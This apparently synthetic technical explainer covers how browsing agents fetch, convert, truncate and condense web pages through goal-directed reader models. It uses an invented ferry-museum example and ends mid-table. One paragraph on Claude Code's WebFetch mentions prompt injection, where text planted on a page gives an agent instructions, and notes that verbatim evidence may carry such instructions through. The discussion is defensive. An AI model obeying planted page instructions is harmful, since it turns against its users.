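# Query-focused page extraction and reader models in browsing agents

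## Why browsing agents condense the pages they fetch

A browsing agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web and opening pages through software tools. The model can only read and write text, so it writes a search query or web address, and a program carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. In many agents, a second model or a filter picks out the parts of a fetched page relevant to the agent's current goal, and the agent receives only this much shorter text.

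The agent model plans the search, calls the tools and writes the answer. The reader model reads a fetched page and returns a report to the agent model. It may be a separate model or a second call to the same one. The extract is the text that replaces the page.

An invented case makes this concrete. A maritime museum has a page of 12,000 tokens on five ferries. (A token is the unit in which models read text, about three quarters of an English word, so the page runs to some 9,000 words.) Most of it is prose about routes and crews, but near the top stands a table:

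| Name | Builder | Year of launch | Gross tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Harrow & Sons | 1924 | 412 |
| Curlew | Harrow & Sons | 1928 | 655 |
| Maren | Tolvik Yard | 1931 | 780* |
| Sandpiper | Tolvik Yard | 1937 | 905 |
| Vesta | Crane Brothers | 1949 | 1,240 |

The page gives the Maren's tonnage as 780 with an asterisk, and a footnote explains that the figure is an estimate. Much further down, one sentence names Ingrid Dahl as the ferry's designer. The agent first needs to find which ferry was launched in 1931. Later in the same search, it needs the designer's name and must determine whether the tonnage is certain. An extract that contains only "Maren, 1931" answers only the first of these questions.

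### The loop and what it costs

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop behind most of these agents its usual form. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language with no effect on the outside world. It then writes an action, such as a search, and the tool's reply comes back as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. At step t the model has before it the whole sequence of observations (o) and actions (a) so far:

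c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

This sequence is the context, which also includes the agent's thoughts. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes current agents in nearly the same way, as adding reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool results to the context turn after turn.

The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so the program has to supply the context again each time. If the museum page arrives whole at step 2, its 12,000 tokens are part of the input at step 3, at step 4 and at every step after that. Providers bill by the input token, and the agent's owner therefore pays for the page again at each step. (Many providers charge less for input that repeats an earlier request. That lowers the bill without changing how it grows.)

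Suppose each turn adds about t tokens. The input at turn k is then roughly k × t, and *Agentic Context Management* (2026) adds this up over n turns:

total input = t × n(n + 1)/2

The total grows with the square of n, so a search twice as long uses about four times as many input tokens. If an agent fetches ten pages the size of the museum's, one per turn, keeping the whole pages takes 12,000 × 55, or 660,000, input tokens. With extracts of 1,500 tokens, the agent model reads 82,500 tokens and the reader model, which goes through each page once, reads 120,000, for a total of 202,500. These figures leave out the agent's own reasoning and the tokens generated in writing the extracts. The saving comes from not rereading whole pages on later turns, so an agent that opens one page and answers at once saves nothing.

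*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) measured such growth in a different kind of agent, which moves through images of a place to work out where it is. For Gemini 3 Flash on one of the benchmark's tasks, the median input rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth, and the median episode used 649,000 tokens in total. Each step added only about 800 tokens on average, a small fraction of the length of a typical web page.

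In agents that use pages and files, tool results are the obvious part of the context to shorten. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed real user sessions with systems such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and found that tool results took up the largest share of the context and kept growing throughout the session.

### How many pages fit

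A model can also accept only a limited number of tokens at each step. In *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) put typical limits at 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, and write that a single page can easily exceed 64,000 and may pass a million. Those figures describe long pages. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a collection that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built for testing search agents, the average document has 5,179 words, or roughly 6,900 tokens.

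| What enters the context | Tokens each | Number that fit in 128,000 | Number that fit in 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long page | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Long page | 64,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Museum page | 12,000 | 10 | 21 |
| Average BrowseComp-Plus document | 6,900 | 18 | 37 |
| Extract | 1,500 | 85 | 170 |

These counts assume an otherwise empty context. The real numbers are lower because the question, the instructions and the agent's reasoning also take up room. Li and colleagues measured how much text their agent, NestBrowse, processed on a set of hard search questions. After about 20 tool calls, the total had passed 128,000 tokens and about 85% of the tasks were still unfinished. Even perfect search does not remove the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B every document it needed, it still failed on 50 of 830 questions because the documents alone exceeded its context.

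Some models accept a million tokens or more. A higher limit lets an agent gather more text before it runs out of room, but the model still has to reread that text, and long contexts may also make its work worse. Anthropic describes a gradual decline in which models stay highly capable over long contexts but may retrieve details and reason across distant passages less precisely. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reported that in preliminary experiments, long and redundant documents could disrupt a model's reasoning. The paper attributed this partly to the training of the reasoning models of the time, which had focused so heavily on hard problems that the models became worse at understanding long documents. This explanation may hold less well for later models.

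The simplest remedy is to cut every page off after a fixed length. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues showed the agent only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one document still had the answer within those 512 tokens. Yet when they gave gpt-4.1 a second tool that opened whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, though it used the tool less than twice per question. The weaker Qwen3-32B seldom used the tool and gained little, from 10.36% to 11.69%. Whole documents probably help because these questions rest on several clues, and the passages that confirm them can be anywhere on a page. A cut after 512 tokens might well keep the museum's table, for example, but would lose the designer.

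### From address to extract

A tool that condenses by relevance needs to know what is relevant. The agent model supplies this as a goal, a sentence that it passes along with the address. An extract-by-goal tool takes the two and returns an extract, and the work falls into six steps:

1. **Fetch.** A program requests the address and receives the page, usually as HTML, the markup language of the web.
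2. **Convert.** It turns the HTML into plain text or light markup and drops menus, scripts and the like. If the museum's table loses its column headings here, no later step can restore them.
3. **State a goal.** The agent model writes, say, "find the ferry launched in 1931". In time this comes first, since the goal travels in the same call as the address, and the agent model has to write it without having seen the page.
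4. **Extract.** A reader model or a filter goes through the converted text with the goal in hand. It can work by selection, keeping some of the page's own sentences, passages or words, or it can write a summary in new words.
5. **Return.** The tool places the extract in the context, where the agent model reads it again at every later step.
6. **Keep or discard the source.** The tool stores the converted page for another look or throws it away. If it has thrown the page away, the agent has to fetch it again, and by then the page may have changed.

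The choice at step 4 matters most for exact values. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports from preliminary experiments that ordinary prose and code tolerate heavy compression, but one wrong character in a file path, identifier or checksum can make a later action fail. The same risk applies to a ship's tonnage. "About 800 tons" is a fair paraphrase of the museum's table, but an agent can't use it to find an exact match in a shipping register.

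### Condensing a page and summarizing a history

When a session grows too long, an agent program can also have a model summarize everything so far (the question, the reasoning and the tool results) and continue from the summary. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists this among Anthropic's recommendations under the name "compacting", to be done as the conversation nears the context limit. Writers often use "compression" and "summarization" both for this method and for condensing fetched pages.

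A page reader processes one document when it arrives, using a goal the agent has just stated. Its mistakes are limited to that document, which the agent can usually fetch again. Context compaction has no such goal. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the problem so that the program must commit to a summary before the next query exists. Each further round of compaction summarizes the previous round's output, so it can only lose more information.

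Extracts make t smaller, but the total number of tokens processed still grows with the square of the number of turns. Compacting can cap the whole context at W tokens, which limits the total to n × W. *Agentic Context Management* gives the ratio of the uncapped total to the capped total as t(n + 1)/2W. With extracts of 1,500 tokens and a limit of 30,000, the two totals are equal at 39 turns, and at 99 turns the uncapped search uses two and a half times as many tokens. Long-running agents therefore have reason to use both extracts and compacting, though a detail like the footnote about the Maren's tonnage could then be lost at either step.

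### Where the practice came from

The first well-known browsing agent, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), wrote its answers without access to the pages it had visited. It used versions of GPT-3 trained to operate a text-only browser with commands for searching, clicking, scrolling and quoting. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only record of earlier steps was a written summary of the browser's state. When the model issued a quote command, the program checked that the quoted words appeared on the page and saved them with the page's title and domain. At the end, the model composed its answer from the question and the saved quotations. The stated purpose of the quotations was to let human raters check answers without researching each question themselves, not to reduce cost.

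ReAct's tools returned even less. Its search action gave the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, and its lookup action gave the next sentence containing a chosen string. Yao and colleagues kept the tools weak on purpose, to make the model reason about what to retrieve. But the weak tools also contributed to failures. In 23% of the failed runs they sampled and labelled by hand, the search had returned either nothing or no useful information.

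Tools that took a question along with a page's address appeared in the hobbyist and open-source agents of 2023. Weng (2023) lists AutoGPT, the best known, among several proof-of-concept demos. A function in an early version of AutoGPT takes an address and a question, loads the page, summarizes its text to address the question, and returns the summary with up to five links, the first ones it finds. The WebBrowser tool in LangChain, a library for building agents, works similarly. Given an address and a description of what to find, it picks the most relevant snippets and summarizes those. Without a description, it summarizes the whole page. Its documentation includes a sample run from April 2023.

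By 2025 researchers were giving the reader more information to work with. In Search-o1, a separate call to the same model reads the retrieved documents along with the current query and the agent's reasoning so far. It first writes an analysis, and only the refined text that follows enters the main line of reasoning. *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader browse for itself. Its Deep Web Explorer can run further searches and click links before it returns a concise result, and in the system's report-writing mode the pages it visited are stored for later use. In the NestBrowse study, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote that most existing agents of this type had a search tool and a page tool that takes a goal. Their own agent adds clicking and form-filling.

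### The tests

Four sets of questions supply much of the evidence on page readers.

- BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, which human writers made hard to solve but gave short, easily checked answers, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains.
- BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of those questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, in which annotators confirmed an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.
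- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions that call for reasoning, browsing and the use of tools, and on which people scored 92% when GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%.
- XBench-DeepSearch is a Chinese set of 100 questions that, according to *ReThinker* (2026), domain experts write and regularly refresh, and each of them takes several steps of searching and comparison across sources.

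BrowseComp-Plus is the most useful of the four for work on page readers. It lets a tester give two readers exactly the same documents, which the live web does not allow. Its annotators also marked the spans of text that support each clue, so a tester can check whether an extract kept that evidence. Given all the relevant documents, gpt-4.1 answered 93.49% of the benchmark's questions, compared with 43.61% when it had to search for them and decide which to open. Search probably accounts for most of that gap, since the model cannot open a document it never finds.

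## Converting a web page to text

Before any model reads a page, a program fetches it, converts it to text and usually cuts the text to a maximum length. A stronger reader model or a better-worded goal cannot recover what is lost in these steps.

### Downloading a page or rendering it

The simplest way to get a page is to download the HTML file that the server sends. On many sites this file is nearly empty, and scripts (small programs that the browser runs) load the content afterwards. To get that content, a tool has to render the page. It opens the page in a browser, usually one without a visible window, waits for the scripts to finish and reads the result. Rendering takes longer and needs more computing power, and some widely used tools don't do it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for page fetching in the Claude API, lists sites rendered with JavaScript as unsupported.

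Agent Ecosystem Testing, a project that records what AI tools receive when they fetch web pages, tried Claude's API web fetch tool on a long programming tutorial. The project's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports that the tool returned only the title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder. The instructions for Python, Java and other languages were missing because scripts load them. Claude recognized the cause in this case, where almost nothing had arrived, but partial losses are harder to spot. The project's *Platform Comparisons* reports that the coding tool Windsurf Cascade received sites that depend on scripts at about 20–35% of their expected size.

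Some facts are in the downloaded file but not in the visible text. Many shops store product details as JSON-LD, which is structured data inside a script element. A converter that deletes every script deletes these details too, so a tool meant for prices or specifications should read the JSON-LD first.

### Removing menus and other clutter

Most of a page's HTML has nothing to do with its subject. Converters try to keep the main content and remove "boilerplate", such as menus, advertisements, cookie notices and footers. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested 13 converters on 2,008 pages of seven types. The score, F1, combines precision (how many of the extracted words belong to the main content) with recall (how many of the main content's words the converter extracted). A perfect extraction scores 1. These are the results for four of the converters on the 1,497 pages of the development set:

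| Page type | Pages | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | ReaderLM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 793 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Documentation | 91 | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.888 | 0.776 |
| Service | 165 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.751 | 0.708 |
| Forum | 113 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.575 | 0.589 |
| Product grid | 117 | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.518 | 0.415 |
| Listing | 99 | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
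| Single product | 119 | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.562 | 0.464 |
| All pages | 1,497 | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.741 |
| Milliseconds per page | | 44 | 1,570 | 97 | 10,410 |

The choice of converter hardly matters on articles. On forums, some converters classify users' posts as a comment section and remove them. On listings, a converter may return a single entry as the whole page. Foley developed rs-trafilatura and tuned it on the pages in the table, so the table favours it. It also led on 511 held-out pages, scoring 0.903 to Trafilatura's 0.841.

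Two of the four converters are language models. MinerU-HTML labels each element of the page as main content or not, while ReaderLM-v2 rewrites the whole page as Markdown, a light markup that uses plain characters for headings, lists and tables. Rewriting takes over 10 seconds per page on a data-center chip and can change a number in the text. Papers on MinerU-HTML report a much larger lead over Trafilatura than Foley found. *Dripper* (2025) reports 0.878 for MinerU-HTML and 0.640 for Trafilatura, on a benchmark built by the model's own developers. The two comparisons used different pages and scoring rules, and neither gap reliably predicts the gap on another set of pages.

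Foley also checked for short phrases that a correct extraction must contain. The best converter found 75.6% of them, and Trafilatura found 69.5%. Goose3 let in the least boilerplate but missed half of the required phrases. For an extract-by-goal tool, missing text is usually the worse error, because the reader model can ignore a leftover menu. Resiliparse found 74.5% of the phrases but let in more than three times as much boilerplate as Trafilatura. A converter like this may therefore suit such a tool better than its F1 score suggests, as long as the extra text doesn't push the content past a length limit.

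### Markdown and page snapshots

After cleaning, most tools convert the remaining HTML to Markdown, which models handle well and which uses fewer tokens. WebFetch, the page tool in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does this before a small model reads the result. Tools for agents that click and fill in forms often return a snapshot of the page's structure instead, based on the description that browsers prepare for screen readers. The snapshot lists each element with its role, such as heading, link or table cell, and the agent can refer to an element when it acts. Making the snapshot requires rendering the page, and the labels make the text longer.

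Conversion can also keep the wrong parts of a page. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Methodology* describes a test by Dachary Carey in which Claude Code's reader model received only CSS, the code that sets a page's fonts and layout. The Claude API's fetch tool returned no CSS from the same page, but its output was still mostly menus. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw* reports that 81% of the text came before the first heading, and 97.5% on a longer page.

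Some servers offer a Markdown version, which avoids much of this. The Markdown version of the shorter page had 6,024 characters, compared with 25,925 from the HTML, and its first heading came after 314 characters. WebFetch requests Markdown first, and any other fetch tool can do the same by adding one line to its request.

### What happens to tables

A table's meaning depends on position. The number 780 is the Maren's gross tonnage only because it stands in the Maren's row and under the right heading. Suppose the museum's HTML names each builder once, in a merged cell that covers the rows of all its ferries. The rows for the Maren and the Sandpiper then look like this:

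```
<tr><td>Maren</td><td rowspan="2">Tolvik Yard</td><td>1931</td><td>780<sup>*</sup></td></tr>
<tr><td>Sandpiper</td><td>1937</td><td>905</td></tr>
```

The instruction `rowspan="2"` stretches the builder's cell over both rows, so the Sandpiper's row contains only three cells of its own. A simple converter ignores the instruction, writes out the cells in order and drops the raised asterisk:

| Name | Builder | Year of launch | Gross tonnage |
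|---|---|---|---|
| Maren | Tolvik Yard | 1931 | 780 |
| Sandpiper | 1937 | 905 | |

The converted table now lists 1937 as the Sandpiper's builder and 905 as its launch year. A capable reader model might guess what went wrong, but it would have no such clue if both columns held plausible years. The Maren's tonnage looks certain because it is no longer linked to the footnote. If the converter also lost the heading row, 780 could be mistaken for a number of passengers. Units could be lost too, since many tables give "km" or "in thousands" only in the heading.

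Headings that span several columns cause a similar problem. Standard Markdown can't show that a heading such as "Revenue" covers two columns, Q1 and Q2, so "Revenue" may end up above Q1 alone. HTML can express merged cells and nested headings. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) propose an extended Markdown that marks them with a few extra symbols. They tested it with five language models, mainly on 1,089 artificial tables, and it matched HTML's accuracy with fewer tokens. They kept only questions on which two small models agreed with the reference answer, which may have removed the hardest ones.

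Tests on documents suggest that Markdown's limits matter less than one might expect:

- *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compared the two formats on two sets of financial questions. Markdown used 8–17% fewer tokens, and accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher than with HTML.
- In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications, most models did best with HTML. Markdown came close with 42% fewer tokens.
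- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found HTML better for 7 of 11 agents, by a slight margin overall.

These experiments compare formats for tables that the software has already captured. On the open web, the converter may lose the table or some of its cells before the choice of format matters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three common converters on pages with tables. jusText generally removed the tables. Trafilatura tried to write them as Markdown but could lose cell contents. Resiliparse separated columns with spaces and sometimes ran two columns together.

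Li and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix with 20% table pages, using a different converter's output for each model, and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. A model trained on twice as much text without the added table pages scored 1.1%. This is indirect evidence about page readers, because it measures what models learned from the converted pages, not how well a trained model reads them. Li and colleagues also can't rule out that other differences between the converters contributed.

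More direct comparisons also show Trafilatura doing poorly on tables. On pages that contain them, *AICC* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.769 for MinerU-HTML and 0.551 for Trafilatura. *PACE* (2026), a system that adapts its extraction to each publisher, more than doubled Trafilatura's table score across 21 publishers and domains. GPT-5.4 produced the reference tables, so its mistakes may affect the result.

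Keeping every cell and its heading therefore matters more for a tool builder than choosing between HTML and Markdown. A converter can repeat a merged cell's value in each row it covers and join stacked headings into one, such as "Revenue, Q1". It can also leave complicated tables in HTML and use Markdown for everything else. It needs to keep footnote marks and the notes they point to.

When a converter drops a table, it sometimes keeps the sentence that introduced it. In December 2026, one converter's text version of Anthropic's page on Claude Code's tools introduced a table of fixes for blocked fetches, but no table followed. A program can detect missing tables by searching for such sentences, or by comparing the number of tables in the HTML with the number in the converted text.

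### PDF files

A PDF file records each character's position on the page. Many files don't mark paragraphs, columns or table cells, so the extraction software has to infer them from the spacing. It may read straight across two columns of an article, or attach a number to the wrong row of a table. A scanned document contains only images, so the software has to recognize the text first.

Support for PDFs varies. The Claude API extracts their text automatically, and Anthropic estimates that a 500 kB research paper takes up 125,000 tokens, which would nearly fill a 128,000-token context window. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that PDF fetches failed in Google's Gemini API, contrary to its documentation.

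A tool can also skip text extraction and give the model a picture of the table. In *TeleTables*, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 85.6% with HTML to 77.2%. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* reported better results with two newer models, Qwen 3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V, for which small images at 64 tokens scored between 0.7 points below and 8.5 points above Markdown. Pictures may therefore be a reasonable fallback when a table's extracted text is visibly broken, though these results don't show how well they work on poor scans.

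### Cutting to a maximum length

Tools usually limit the length of the converted text just before passing it to the reader model. In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Shilkov (2025) inspected Claude Code as it ran in October 2025 and found that WebFetch downloaded up to about 10 MB, then cut the converted text at 100 KB and added a warning. Anthropic's *Tools reference* confirmed in September 2026 that WebFetch cuts large pages at a fixed number of characters, but gave no figure. Other tools' limits differ widely. In *fix(tools/fetch): cap fetch tool at 50K tokens*, Rocha describes a change that lowered the limit in the coding agent Crush from 5 MB to 200 KB so that a single page could no longer overflow the context.

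The table applies some of these limits to the museum's page. The page's 12,000 tokens are about 48,000 characters, assuming about four characters per token, the ratio in Anthropic's estimates.

| Tool | Observed cut | Approximate tokens | Share of the museum page kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API fetch tool, one test | 20,696 characters | 5,200 | 43% |
| Cursor, shortest of several methods | 28 KB | 7,000 | 58% |
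| Claude Code WebFetch, October 2025 | 100 KB | 25,000 | 100% |
| Crush | 200 KB | 50,000 | 100% |

When Agent Ecosystem Testing tested the Claude API without setting a limit, the text broke off mid-word after 20,696 characters. The same tool returned 25,925 characters from another page, so 20,696 can't be a fixed ceiling on its output. The limit may apply to the page at an earlier stage of processing. The project also reports that a limit of 5,000 tokens let through 17,186 characters, and treats this as a large overshoot, but that compares tokens with characters. At four characters per token, 17,186 characters are about 4,300 tokens, which is within the limit.

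Truncating a page removes more of its main content when menus are left in the text. With the 5,000-token limit, the returned text ended inside a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began. A tool should therefore remove boilerplate before truncating the text.

If a tool offers a page in parts, an agent can ask for the rest. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as code hosts and project trackers. After a shortened response, the agents never requested the second part. This didn't hold in two other collections of logs, but a tool's designer still can't count on the agent to ask.

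Petrova and colleagues also asked five models to pick the file containing the relevant code from lists of files. Their better ranking put the right file first in 70–72% of the lists, up from 50%, but no model's accuracy changed significantly. The models could find the file wherever it appeared in the list. If the same is true of web pages, including the relevant passage in the text matters more than moving it to the top.

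### How a silent cut shows itself

Suppose the goal is to find the Maren's designer, but a tool passes on only the first 43% of the museum's page, and Ingrid Dahl's name appears much further down. The reader model reports that the page does not name a designer, which is true only of the text it received. The agent model receives only this report, so it may rule out the museum as a source or conclude that no record of the designer exists.

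Missing scripts, a dropped table, and a goal that didn't ask for the fact all produce the same report, and models are poor at telling these causes apart. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Claude-interpreted vs Raw*, Claude attributed missing content to scripts and overlooked that the tool had also cut the text. It estimated that another page was about 14,000 characters long when it had received 25,925.

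The program that fetches the page should report the cut, because it can count exactly how much text was kept. Claude Code already does this for files on the user's computer. When a file is too long, its reading tool returns the first part with a notice of how much that is and how to get more. A page tool can attach a similar notice to the finished extract, such as "first 20,000 of 48,000 characters read". If the notice appears only in the reader model's input, for example as a warning where the text was cut, the agent gets it only if the reader repeats it.

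## Extracting what a stated goal asks for

Once a page is plain text, a reader model searches it for what the agent's goal asks for. The reader's output depends on the wording of the goal and on fixed instructions that the tool wraps around it. The agent model receives only a short description of the tool, so it writes the goal without access to those instructions.

### The three fields of Alibaba's visit tool

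In the usual design, the program pastes the page text and the goal into a template and sends them to the reader model in a single request. The request doesn't include the user's question, the agent's reasoning or any earlier page. If the goal is "find the ferry launched in 1931", nothing in the request indicates that the agent will soon need the name of the ferry's designer.

A widely copied template comes from Tongyi Lab, the group at Alibaba behind the search agent in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The agent's page tool, called visit, takes one or more addresses and a goal. Li and colleagues, from the same lab, print the template in their NestBrowse paper. The reader model has to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can take apart. The right-hand column shows what it might write about the museum's page:

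| Field | Instruction | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| rational | Locate the sections or data that bear directly on the goal | The table near the top has a column for the year of launch. |
| evidence | Extract the most relevant information, in its full original context as far as possible | Name: Maren. Builder: Tolvik Yard. Year of launch: 1931. Gross tonnage: 780* |
| summary | Write a concise paragraph and judge how much the information contributes to the goal | The ferry launched in 1931 is the Maren. This fully answers the goal. |

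The order of the fields probably matters, because a language model writes from beginning to end and what it puts in one field can guide the next. Naming the right part of the page first, in the "rational" field (the template's own spelling), should make the model less likely to copy from the wrong part. The visit tool then passes on only the evidence and the summary. The page tool in *ToolSmith* (2026), an agent that also works with images, returns the same two fields.

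The evidence quotes selected parts of the page, which the agent needs for exact names and figures. The summary is quicker to use, and its assessment of the page helps the agent decide whether to look elsewhere. The agent can also compare the two. If the summary gives the Maren's tonnage as 780 and the evidence has "780*", the agent can notice the asterisk and check what it means.

The template's instruction never to miss important information is hard to apply, because the reader model can judge importance only by the goal, and a footnote about tonnage is irrelevant when the goal is to find a launch year. The template sets no maximum length and explicitly allows evidence of more than three paragraphs. It also gives no instruction for a page with nothing relevant on it, so the reader model may fill the fields with something loosely related. The prompt in *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026) instructs the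 reader model to return empty evidence in this case.

When the reader model returns nothing, the visit tool cuts the page text to 70% of its length and tries again, without notifying the agent. Three such cuts leave about a third of the page. If the reply still isn't valid JSON after several attempts, the tool writes in the evidence field that the page could not be accessed, even though it fetched the page successfully. The agent may then give up on a good source. A tool should report a failed download, a failed extraction and a page without relevant content as three different results.

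### One template in many agents

Nearly the same template appears in several agents from 2026. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it almost word for word. *SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, turns the fields into headings and adds an instruction to remove advertisements and navigation first. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), from OPPO, the first field explains why the extracted content is relevant, and the evidence must be verbatim or minimally edited excerpts. Its reader model also receives the page's URL, which could help it judge what kind of source it is reading. *G-ReAct* (2026) and Lagent, a general library for building agents, also use the template.

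QUEST copies outputs as well as wording. Xie and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch on thousands of artificial tasks and used the visit tool's outputs to train their own models to extract relevant information from a page. They kept a run for training if its final result scored high enough. An agent can reach the right answer even when one of its extracts left out a footnote, so the new models may also have learned some of the old reader's omissions.

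A tool builder can learn little from the agents' scores about whether the template is good, because so many agents use almost the same template while differing in their models, training and search engines.

A log of goals and extracts is more informative. Qianwen's *web scraping*, the documentation for a commercial page tool, shows that the response developers receive includes a goal and an output for every call. If an answer omits the Maren's designer, developers can check whether the agent ever requested that information.

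### Long pages in pieces

The visit tool cuts each page at 95,000 tokens. NestBrowse reads long pages in pieces instead. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop inside a single tool call:

1. The agent model opens a page by visiting an address or clicking a link, and passes a goal g.
2. The program splits the page's text P into segments P₁, P₂, …, P_N.
3. It creates an empty workspace W.
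4. For each segment in turn, the model extracts what is relevant to the goal, and the program adds this to the workspace: W ← W ∪ f(Pᵢ, g)
5. After the last segment, the tool returns W. Nothing else from the page enters the agent's context.

The loop always runs to the end of the page, even if the first segment already contains the answer. This takes more compute, but it catches a correction or a second candidate answer further down. Since the model reads the whole page, Li and colleagues left out scrolling and in-page search.

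The museum's page would fit in a single call, but suppose the program splits it into three segments of 4,000 tokens, with the footnote at the end of the third. The goal is again to find the ferry launched in 1931.

| Segment | What it contains | Workspace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The table of ferries | The Maren's row: Tolvik Yard, 1931, 780* |
| 2 | The sentence naming Ingrid Dahl | Probably unchanged |
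| 3 | The note that the asterisk marks an estimate | The Maren's row, perhaps with the note |

The model leaves out Dahl's name because the goal didn't ask for a designer. The note is more likely to be kept because, from the second segment on, the prompt also contains the evidence and summary collected so far, which the formula doesn't show. The model can connect the note in segment 3 with the asterisk it copied from segment 1. Reading the segments separately and in parallel would be faster, but a note about an asterisk would mean little on its own.

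The actual prompts differ from the formula in another way. The symbol ∪ stands for a union, in which everything already in the workspace stays there. The prompt, however, tells the model to merge the old findings with the new ones into a single consolidated result. A closer description would be:

Wᵢ = F(Pᵢ, g, Wᵢ₋₁)

The model rewrites the workspace at every step, and each time it may shorten or change something it had copied correctly. If, for example, a detail from the first segment has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving all 19 rewrites on a 20-segment page and reaching the agent is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%. Li and colleagues don't report such losses, and the true loss rate may be much lower. A builder can avoid most of the risk by having the program append new evidence unchanged and letting the model rewrite only the summary.

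Where the program splits the page also matters. If a cut falls inside a table, the rows after it lose their column headings, and the model could again misread 780 as a number of passengers. It is safer to cut between paragraphs and repeat the heading row when a table is too long for one segment.

The extra waiting is a bigger drawback than the extra reading. A page of a million tokens, split into segments of 50,000, takes 20 calls, made one after another. With a workspace of 1,500 tokens, carrying the earlier findings into each later call adds only 28,500 tokens to the million.

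### Free-form prompts and bare answers

Claude Code's WebFetch takes a URL and a free-form prompt. The prompt is required, and the agent cannot request the raw page. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* gives the template as it stood in October 2025, with the page text first, then the agent's prompt, then a few rules for Haiku 3.5, the small model that answered. The answer had to be concise and based only on the page. Each quotation was limited to 125 characters, and any text outside quotation marks had to differ from the page's wording.

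This is nearly the opposite of the visit tool's instruction to preserve the original context. The Maren's row fits into 125 characters, but the whole table doesn't, so the reader model has to quote it in pieces or paraphrase it. That does little harm when a programmer asks what a library is for, but names, figures and commands need to be exact, and a rule against repeating the original wording gets in the way. The template made an exception for open-source software, within the terms of its license.

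Shilkov suggests three reasons for the design: lower cost, copyright, and protection against prompt injection, in which text planted on a page gives an agent instructions. A planted instruction would have to manipulate the small model and then, through its paraphrase, the main one. Verbatim evidence offers less protection because a reader model that copies a passage also copies any instruction planted in it. Verbatim text makes the visit tool's evidence field easier to check against the page, but probably also easier to attack.

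Other tools return an answer without separate evidence. The page tool in *VSearcher* (2026) writes a single paragraph in response to the goal. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent model writes a concise summary guided by the goal, without calling a second model. In *WebExplorer* (2025), Google's Gemini Flash answers a query about the page. The link_summary_tool in *TRAVERSE* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) takes a question and one or more addresses and returns a summary with a status code. The code lets the agent distinguish a technical failure from an unhelpful page, but a success code doesn't mean that the page contained an answer.

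With such a tool, an agent that asks for the Maren's tonnage may get only "780". The agent can't see that an asterisk is missing or that the reader model took the figure from the wrong row. TRAVERSE has a separate verification stage, in which the agent checks its proposed answer against a list of criteria. But the agent uses the same page tool there, so the check also relies on summaries. Asking again helps only if the reader model doesn't repeat its mistake.

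Despite these drawbacks, TRAVERSE's 35-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on BrowseComp, compared with 70.1% for SearchArt and 64.6% for QUEST, whose templates include evidence. The agents differ in many other ways, so this is a poor test of evidence fields, but an agent can evidently answer most of these questions without one. BrowseComp's short answers may suit tools that lack an evidence field. An agent needs more of the page's own wording to write a report that cites its sources and states how certain its figures are.

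DeepVoyager-VL applies a stricter rule to images. The agent can use the reader model's descriptions to choose an image, but it has to load the image itself before basing an answer on it. A text tool could likewise require the agent to open the original passage before relying on a summary for numbers or quotations.

### How to word the goal

Developers mostly leave the wording of the goal to the agent model. WebExplorer's description of this input is only "The query to this url content." TRAVERSE's description is barely longer and mentions a question to answer or requirements for the summary. A developer who wants better goals can start by writing a better description.

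Three wordings for the museum's page show what is at stake. The extracts are what a competent reader model would probably return.

| Goal | Likely extract | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ferry launched in 1931. | The Maren's row | The designer, perhaps the footnote |
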